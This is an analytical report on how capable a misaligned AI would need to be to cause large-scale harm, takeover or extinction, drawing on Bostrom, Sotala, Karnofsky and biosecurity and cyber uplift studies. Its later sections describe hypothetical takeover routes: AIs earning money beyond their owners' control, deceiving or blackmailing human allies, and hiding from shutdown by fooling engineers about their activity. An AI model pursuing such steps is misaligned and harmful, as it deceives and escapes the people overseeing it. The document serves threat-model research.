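# What capabilities a misaligned AI would need to cause catastrophe

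## The question and its terms

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing on such systems is about whether they will arise and how engineers might prevent them. A separate question is how capable one would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

An AI can be misaligned without being able to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a goal nobody intended, but it did no harm because all it could do was walk to the wrong place.

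The same paper lists three conditions for AI systems to slip out of human control permanently: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. This report assumes the propensity in order to examine capabilities separately from the large dispute over whether AI will turn out misaligned. Opportunity is harder to set aside, because it partly determines what an AI can do with its capabilities. An AI with access to cloud computing, for example, can try things that a customer-service chatbot cannot.

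Two people can agree on everything an AI system is able to do and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Suppose a company runs a few thousand copies of a system that can work around the clock as well as a good programmer or accountant. Someone who thinks good plans and persuasive messages are enough to gain power may believe the copies could take over, while someone who thinks power depends on armies, money and long-standing relationships will see them as remote employees whose access the company can revoke the same day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, compares a future AI's lead over people to a person's lead over a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, one of a series of online reading-group notes on the book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks whether the right comparison is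 an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have never ruled them.

Regulators already need some answer to this question. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control as an incident that leading AI developers should identify and report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" on abilities that could undermine human control. Drawing such lines seems to require a view on how much ability is too much.

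### A scale of capability

The natural starting point is human-level AI, meaning an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collected the definitions in use and found no agreement among them. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" that measures the share of human jobs machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Unlike Wozniak's test, the remote-worker definition doesn't require physical skills. This matters for catastrophe because an AI without hands has to get people or other machines to do its physical work.

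Many copies of a trained model, called instances, can run at the same time. A thousand copies of a human-level AI are more like a thousand employees with identical training than like one highly intelligent machine.

Above the single person, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), gives a way to extend the scale (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if, on most intellectual tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. A 1-hour AGI would beat them at exams and at most office tasks, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Adding a headcount gives the (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. The scale then looks roughly like this, with group sizes in the two middle rows that are only illustrative:

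| Step | Whose intellectual work the AI can outdo | In the (*t*, *n*) notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One skilled person | a professional working alone at a computer | (1 month, 1) |
| A team of experts | a research group with a year to spend on a problem | (1 year, 10) |
| A large organisation | a big company or a government ministry | (1 year, 100,000) |
| All of humanity combined | everyone alive, working together | (1 year, 8 billion) |
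| Beyond | work that no number of people could do | none |

Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean the fourth row. The word more commonly has a weaker meaning, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work but need not outperform all of them together. Bostrom's sketch of how machine intelligence might grow has similar stages. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, lists them in order: human level, the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, the level where one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally "strong superintelligence".

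The notation leaves out speed and resources, which both matter a good deal in a conflict. Ngo explains in the discussion under the post that it compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. An AI that needed ten years to do better than a government could in one would still qualify, but would probably lose to that government. The notation also covers only thinking, so an AI could match the thinking of eight billion people without having their land, weapons or money.

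An AI can be on different rows of the table for different skills. It could be at the top in breaking into computers and below the first row in running a business. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) defines a "savant" as a computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few fields, which includes pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold. Anyone who asks how capable a dangerous AI must be therefore has to specify which fields they mean.

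### A scale of outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. *Large-scale harm* means deaths or damage on the scale of a major war or pandemic, after which people still govern themselves. *Takeover* means that AI systems seize enough power that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. *Extinction* is the death of every human.

Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", which does not correspond exactly to any of these terms. Bengio and colleagues use it for AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI hiding on rented servers might be beyond anyone's control and still have almost no power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

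A capability that is enough to cause one of these outcomes may fall far short of what another requires. Suppose an AI's only outstanding skill is breaking into computer networks, and it uses that skill to cut off electricity across half a continent for two months in winter. Water pumps would stop, hospitals would close, and millions might die. This would be large-scale harm, but other continents would still have power, the survivors would still have governments and engineers, and the AI's skill would not help it reach people who live without computer networks. The blackout might well also shut down the computers the AI was running on.

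The more severe of the three outcomes do not necessarily include the less severe ones. A takeover need not kill anyone, and an AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever ruling anything, if its own machines failed soon after the last people who could repair them died.

### "Smarter than humanity combined"

Arguments about the most capable AI systems often rest on the phrase "smarter than all of humanity combined". Bostrom's distinction between three forms of superintelligence shows that it could mean several things. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at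 least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

A mind can think much faster than any person and still do less thinking in total than humanity. Bostrom thought very large speed-ups were possible because computer components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. In a more modest case, a single mind of ordinary human quality might run a million times faster than a person. In one year it would get through a million years of thought, one step after another, which is a longer chain of reasoning than any human institution has completed. In the same year, eight billion people live through eight billion years of experience, eight thousand times as much. Whether this mind is "smarter than humanity" depends on whether one measures the length of the chain or the total amount of thought.

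A billion copies of a good engineer running at normal speed would outnumber the world's engineers many times over, and they would be formidable on any project that splits into separate parts. On a problem that has to be solved in sequence, they might do little better than one. *Superintelligence 5*, also from the reading group, illustrates this with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Large groups are also slow. A shop's owners may have spent months thinking carefully about how to deter theft, but when somebody pockets a packet of chewing gum, a single employee responds, no faster than one person can.

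Quality is the hardest of the three to picture. The reading-group notes compare it to the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. No number of chimpanzees, however fast, would produce a proof in geometry. A mind with a similar advantage over people could do things that all of humanity could not do in practice, and it might do so while being only slightly better than people at the things they already do well.

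AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. By his definition, an AI or group of AIs that merely equalled a large company would not be superintelligent, even though it would be far more capable than any individual.

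Bostrom also argues that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others, even though they differ in what they can do directly. That may be right given unlimited time. But a misaligned AI with human opponents might not have that much time, in which case the form it starts with matters.

Two further mistakes are common. One is to assume that an AI smarter than any human is also smarter than all humans combined. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) distinguishes the two, arguing that a single agent with all the abilities of existing AI programs would on average outperform any person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". The other is to overlook the AI systems that would be on the opposing side. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" for an AI that sets out to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research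 and making money. *Superintelligence 8* notes that he counts them as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. That includes whatever other AI systems people have by then, so the threshold rises as ordinary AI improves.

### Power over and power to

The question concerns power as well as intelligence. Power here means whatever helps an agent reach a wide range of goals, such as money, computers, weapons, authority or allies. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales adopts a definition of this kind from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and points out that arguments about AI tend to conflate two senses of the word.

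*Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the ability to take a broad range of actions. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses, but both can gain power to act. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too.

The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money and computers are useful for almost any goal. This argument concerns an AI's power to achieve its goals, and it does not follow that people would lose any power. Bales regards the direct step from "AI gains power" to "humans lose power" as a plain equivocation and thinks the argument needs a further link. The AI might take resources that people depend on, or it might use its wealth to get power over people because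 their labour is useful or their resistance is a threat. This seems correct, so anyone who argues that a very capable AI would cause a catastrophe has to say how the AI would use its capability in a way that leaves people worse off.

Bales describes three forms of human disempowerment, including *domination* and *incapacitation*. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who decides the training and picks the positions has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. An AI that ran a country's payment system and froze the account of anyone who organised against it would be dominating the population. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, with food, shelter and company. An AI could cause this without giving any orders, by using up the land and energy that people depend on.

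*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Everyone on Earth might live well, but no human would have any say in the larger course of events. Takeover, as defined above, is closest to disenfranchisement, and it may or may not involve the other two. The winter blackout, by contrast, incapacitates a great many people but disenfranchises nobody for long. Bales judges that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment.

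### Where opinion divides

Bengio and colleagues report that experts "do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities" AI systems would need to escape control. Some of the experts they cite find human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Even if experts agreed on a list of thresholds, it might not help much, because abilities can combine in ways that nobody yet understands well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded existing studies on how well they measure what they set out to measure. It concluded that loss of control is "not implausible" and attributed the weakness of that verdict to the immaturity of the tests.

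The disagreement is for now largely one of argument. It concerns how capable an AI must be to count as takeover-capable, meaning that action by human institutions within a few months might no longer prevent a takeover, and whether a less capable AI could still do terrible damage. Most positions fall into four groups. The least demanding view holds that a few copies of a human-level AI would be enough for catastrophe if they had one sufficiently dangerous skill. Others think human-level ability would be enough, but only with very large numbers of copies working together like a workforce or an army. A third view is that the decisive danger comes from a single AI so far beyond humanity that no human defence would hold. Some critics reject all three views and maintain that no amount of intelligence is enough without access, resources and trust, which other people can refuse to give.

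## The view that a few human-level AIs with one dangerous skill are enough

The least demanding view is based on the idea that causing a disaster takes much less ability than running a country. To kill ten million people, an AI might need only one skill that nobody could defend against, and it could be mediocre at everything else.

The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala developed this argument in a book chapter and summarized it in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Sotala looks for "disjunctive" paths to catastrophe, meaning several different events that could each be bad enough on their own. Sotala objects to the usual story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world, because critics can fairly complain that too many details all have to come true.

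### Ten million deaths without a takeover

Bostrom described a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for an AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower level, the *major strategic advantage*, which is only "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Such a risk might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people, or about one person in 800. Most governments would survive a loss of that size, so it counts as large-scale harm but falls well short of takeover.

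Sotala uses the term *crucial capabilities* for abilities that would each make an AI dangerous on their own. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and acknowledges that the list is incomplete. An AI doesn't need to be superhuman in every respect to be dangerous, only in those that matter for doing damage. This is a reply to the common criticism that superintelligence is a confused notion because intelligence is not a single quantity, and it holds even if that criticism is right.

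How good the AI must be at its one skill depends on the world's defences against it, as Sotala points out for biological skill. The same hacking ability might be catastrophic while most hospitals run old software, but only a nuisance once they have updated it.

Sotala also notes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war. This is true, but it also supports the opposing view, because that person's power comes from a position other people granted, and a far cleverer person without the launch codes could not do the same.

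Sotala argues that a misaligned AI may have reason to act before it could win outright, because waiting can be risky. An AI that kills ten million people and then gets shut down has achieved very little, whatever its goals were, which is a reason to wait. But if two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, the longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Both therefore have a reason to act early, at worse odds. In a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason this way, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The disorder could then make it harder for institutions to handle the next AI that gets out of control.

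I would expect some of these early moves to be quiet ones, since an AI afraid of its rivals could also just hide.

### The lone-genius objection

History gives reason to doubt that a few human-level AIs could cause a catastrophe. Some brilliant people have wanted to kill on a large scale, but hardly any managed it without a state or an army. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and no scruples about mass murder, yet its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty people. If human-level intelligence and ill will were enough to cause catastrophes, there should have been many more of them.

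The usual reply is that an AI differs from a malicious genius in its speed, its ability to copy itself, the breadth of its knowledge and its lack of fear. An online essay, *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, considers whether the reasons no human has taken over the world would also stop an AI. Some of these reasons also apply to an attacker who only wants to cause mass death, but others apply only to takeover. For example, people seize new opportunities quickly and tend to gang up on anyone who gets too far ahead, but an attacker who only wants mass death doesn't need to get ahead of everyone.

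Thinking faster helps a great deal with work done entirely on a computer but much less with laboratory work, because it doesn't make cells divide any faster.

An AI's ability to copy itself is a better answer to the objection. Lone attackers are rare partly because few people have both the necessary expertise and the wish to kill. But if a skilled AI is misaligned, every copy of it has both. Copying also makes an AI harder to stop. According to the essay, deleting a program's files is far easier than killing a human, but only until the program has copied itself somewhere else.

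A commenter under the essay suggests that if the route to world power has a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping an AI, one AI in a thousand might get through. On those assumptions, the figure would be about one in 23,000, so if a thousand AIs tried independently, there would be about a 4% chance that any succeeded. Copies of the same model would not be independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes. But with only a hundred such obstacles, a single AI would get through more than a third of the time. The danger therefore depends largely on whether mass killing has far fewer obstacles than world conquest, which seems likely for some methods and not for others.

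An AI with broad knowledge could replace a team of specialists. A human specialist usually knows one field, and a conspiracy that recruits several specialists risks one of them talking. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and a misaligned AI would already have that knowledge. This answers the objection where past attackers lacked knowledge, but not where they lacked practice.

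Fearlessness seems to add the least. Many human attackers have been willing to die, and they still didn't kill millions. An AI without fear might also be cautious for other reasons. The essay describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that knows its engineers will switch it off at the end of the year. If a takeover attempt would probably fail, the AI may make the most paperclips by spending the year running its one factory.

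These differences make the lone-genius objection weak for attacks carried out entirely in software and considerably stronger for attacks that need physical work. Some evidence now exists on both kinds of attack.

### Cyberattacks

People are already using AI agents on a large scale to break into computers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers take software that security professionals built to test their own defences, and combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC added that the attackers aren't exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the tools give them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

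These cases involve human criminals using AI tools, so they are evidence about the skill and not about misalignment. They also suggest how useful the skill is against real defences. In early November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because AI can now find old flaws at a once unimaginable scale. In the same speech, he said that defenders were finding the flaws too, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

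This is an example of Sotala's moving threshold. Both attack and defence improved, and a skill that might have been catastrophic against the defences of 2024 mostly strained the people installing updates, at least for some weeks. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because organisations that are slow to update remain exposed, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. By December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was describing a further major increase in offensive ability.

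Even a very successful intrusion would fall far short of causing ten million deaths. To kill that many people, an attacker would probably need something like the two-month winter blackout described earlier, and would have to keep it going while thousands of engineers worked to restore power. AI has made breaking in easier, but sustaining the blackout is a different task, and the engineers would greatly outnumber a few human-level copies.

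### Laboratory biology

If one skill is enough for catastrophe, biology is the most plausible candidate. A virus, unlike a blackout, can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as one reason to worry about biology in particular, since the effects could reach far beyond the first target. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised equipment have lowered some of the material barriers to an attack.

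The main doubt concerns *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people get from practice and find hard to put into words. AI models do well on written questions. One of OpenAI's 2025 models, o3, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But that result doesn't show whether a beginner can turn such advice into working experiments.

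The largest public trial of this took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to eight weeks, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models with safety filters off.

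The AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Other results showed some signs of a benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

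So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore cannot rule out moderate help from the models, but it makes very large help unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the notebooks and chat logs for one of the core tasks and changes the explanation for this result. Participants had to choose pieces of DNA, which is a purely computational problem, and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded at the bench, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41% rather than 21%. The true figure for an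 average beginner might be lower, since the people who chose correctly may already have been more able. But bad advice from the AI was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Studies done entirely on computers find bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of biology problems. Despite this large improvement, most of their answers were still wrong, and AI gave no advantage on one set of long written virology problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, reports that this one had 57 participants.

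Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger effects. In its tests, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also found that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. These results don't directly contradict Hong and colleagues, since writing a good procedure is easier than carrying it out, and a few beginners in their study also succeeded, with and without AI.

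Two smaller laboratory trials are inconclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. The group with AI tended to do better, but the study had only ten participants. An eight-person trial by Anthropic in 2025 found no evidence that AI helped.

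### Hands, materials and decisions

All of these trials measure how much an AI helps a person who wants to succeed. A misaligned AI would instead have to direct the work itself, through people who might not know what they were working on or through automated equipment.

Laboratory work is harder in some ways, because it requires a long series of decisions about what to try next, and AI systems are not yet good at making them. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and compared their choices with what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so this weakness may not last long.

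In other ways the AI's position is easier. It could try to hire trained technicians instead of relying on beginners. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor defence even against human attackers, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hired technicians would already have those skills, but they might also notice something odd and call the police. We can't tell from the Hong trial or the Los Alamos pilot how often that would happen.

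Obtaining materials is a further obstacle, and the studies mostly leave it out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its stock, so their participants never had to buy anything suspicious. Planning studies leave out even more. The AI developer Reflection recently tested whether its model Beam helps beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the test did not measure laboratory skill, access to equipment, or whether the plans would work.

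A group of forecasters estimated that if a future trial like Hong's found a fivefold improvement from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Presumably the risk rises less than the skill because much of the extra skill would go to people who don't want to cause an outbreak or who would fail at some other step. A misaligned AI is assumed to be willing to do harm, so the first of these limits doesn't apply to it. The forecasters' figure may therefore understate the danger from an AI that has the skill itself.

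The skill an AI would need also depends on whether a known weapon would be enough. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about this, and an outside review by MCNAIR urged it to run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Doctors can recognise a known disease and often have a vaccine or treatment for it. If a known pathogen could still kill ten million people, the skill required may be close to what AI systems already have. If it would take a new one, the AI must also be able to do original research, which is much more than the least demanding view assumes.

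## The view that human-level AI in very large numbers is enough

On this view, AIs with ordinary professional ability could take over if there were enough of them. If a handful of AIs cut off a continent's electricity, thousands of engineers would work to restore it. Several hundred million AIs would outnumber those engineers and every army in the world.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the case for this view in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* briefly recounts the older argument, in which a superintelligence manipulates people and invents overpowering weapons, and then considers what would happen if AI never became much cleverer than we are. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a large, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can act only through the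 internet. He thinks people would be right to fear such a population. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that they would want to do this and would cooperate with one another, which other writers dispute.

### Counting the copies

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same machines can run many copies. The number of copies that could run for a year is the computing used in training divided by the computing one copy uses in a year.

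Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would perform 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the sum is:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies

Karnofsky puts the number of AI copies at "several hundred million". That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. Since a copy doesn't sleep, each might do the work of three people working eight-hour days.

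The number of copies depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. Karnofsky supposed that it would come around 2036, after a training run far larger than any so far. He notes that a later date would make the number larger, and by the same logic an earlier date would make it smaller. He also assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate instead, with no other changes, would give 32 million copies. If the training run lasted 100 days instead of a year, the machines used for it could run more than a billion copies at once.

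Even 10% of the world's workers is a minority, so the argument relies on the number of AI copies growing. The copies could earn money to rent more machines, or find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) calls this an AI "population explosion".

### The same sum with current figures

Developers rarely disclose how much computation their largest models need for training or use, so outsiders estimate it. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) estimates that a leading model of 2026 would take 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train and have 1.3 trillion active parameters, the internal numbers it uses each time it produces a token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2.6 × 10¹²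 operations. A commenter under the post cites 13 tokens a second as human speed, at which one copy would use 3.4 × 10¹³ operations a second. Dividing the training operations by the number one copy would use in a year gives about 1.2 million copies.

This is more than 250 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, entirely because the training run is nearly 800 times smaller than the one he assumed. Running each copy would also take about a third of the compute he assumed, which offsets part of that difference.

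Figures from 2025 give a somewhat higher estimate. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Combining these figures gives roughly 2 to 12 million copies, though they come from different models.

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how many machines a company has. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was rising from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year. Counting the chips directly avoids this problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from chip counts and data on ChatGPT use, that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion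 tokens a day.

The number of human workers that OpenAI's output equals depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a programming task that takes a person one hour, and by that measure the output would equal that of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two measures into a middle estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do, so it did not mean that AI could replace 7 million human employees.

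The lowest figure comes from *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book about superintelligence. It estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. This can hardly be a count of human equivalents, because if 200,000 instances produced 19 trillion tokens a day, each would produce about 1,100 a second, roughly a hundred times as fast as a person thinks.

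| Estimate | Number | Share of the world's working-age people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI around 2036 (Cold Takes) | 320 million copies | 6% |
| Leading model of 2026, from the figures in Nesov | 1.2 million copies | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's models in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 million workers (0.4 to 300 million) | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 in August 2025 (If Anyone Builds It) | 200,000 instances | 0.004% |

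Forecasts for future models vary just as much. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, shows that much of the spread comes from one assumption about how much compute it takes to run a model. If that amount grows in proportion to training compute, at the ratio for the early model GPT-3, even the largest training run expected before 2030 would yield fewer than 100,000 human-level copies. If it stays flat as models improve, there could be 100 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world may slow them down.

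The review also points out that an AI that needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work should count as only a thousandth of a person. The first human-level AI may well be inefficient in this way, because one way to make a model more capable is to let it think longer.

### What a smaller number does to the argument

If people destroyed 99% of Karnofsky's 320 million copies, more than 3 million would remain, which is more than the staff of the world's largest employer. His central claim is that something with human skills and a population comparable to ours is a problem for all of civilisation. That claim does not apply to 200,000 copies, which would match only the population of a medium-sized city.

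A smaller number of AI copies could still dominate one field. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI developers at about 10,000, so a million copies would outnumber them a hundred to one.

The number of AI copies could also grow very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In recent years, the cost of running a model of any given ability has fallen at least ninefold a year. If both trends continued after human-level AI arrived, 1.2 million copies would become 320 million in about a year and a half, with people doing most of the work required. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and expects that once AI could take over with a million instances, it would soon have that many.

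A lower starting number mainly gives people time. If there are 320 million copies on the first day, the AI is numerous before anyone has a chance to discover that it is misaligned, whereas starting with 1.2 million gives people perhaps a year in which they might notice and stop adding machines. A misaligned AI would then need to be able to stay undetected for that year, and the calculation of copy numbers doesn't include that ability.

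To run in very large numbers, an AI would also need access to other people's machines. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia. On Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-5, these could run about 25 million digital workers if the company used them for nothing else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing at 10 to 15%, so all the AI chips on Earth could have run roughly 170 to 250 million. This crude estimate suggests that no single developer could have run Karnofsky's numbers at that time, and that an AI would have had to spread to machines belonging to its developer's rivals and many other companies to reach them.

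### From numbers to power

A large population of AIs on a company's servers has no power of its own, because the company can switch it off. Karnofsky describes how the AIs might gain power, beginning with money. Each copy could have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, and together they might build a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. Earning money this way requires no inventions. But the earnings go to whoever owns the servers, so the AIs need funds that their owners don't control.

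They could get around this with human allies, who can sign leases, open bank accounts and rent servers. Property held this way would look like anyone else's to the authorities. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or sincerely promising to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. Threats might even win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

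This step doesn't require any inventions either, but it does require people's cooperation. Karnofsky has since played down AI's ability to persuade. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 after he had joined Anthropic, he said that studies find persuasion has large effects on opinions people hardly care about and tiny effects on how they vote or behave. Payment and blackmail may work better than argument, as they do for human criminals. A large population of AIs could approach thousands of people and would need only a few to agree, although anyone who refused could go to the police.

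The AIs would next need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Most of them would be running in a few large data centres, and people who saw a revolt coming could cut the power. The headquarters might be land and servers that allies own, or the company's own server farm, if the AIs found enough security flaws to make engineers believe every copy was doing its assigned work. AI is already good at finding old flaws in software, as the British warnings about cyberattacks show, so this deception also seems possible without new science. Keeping it up for months, while other people and programs check the same systems, would be much harder than breaking in once.

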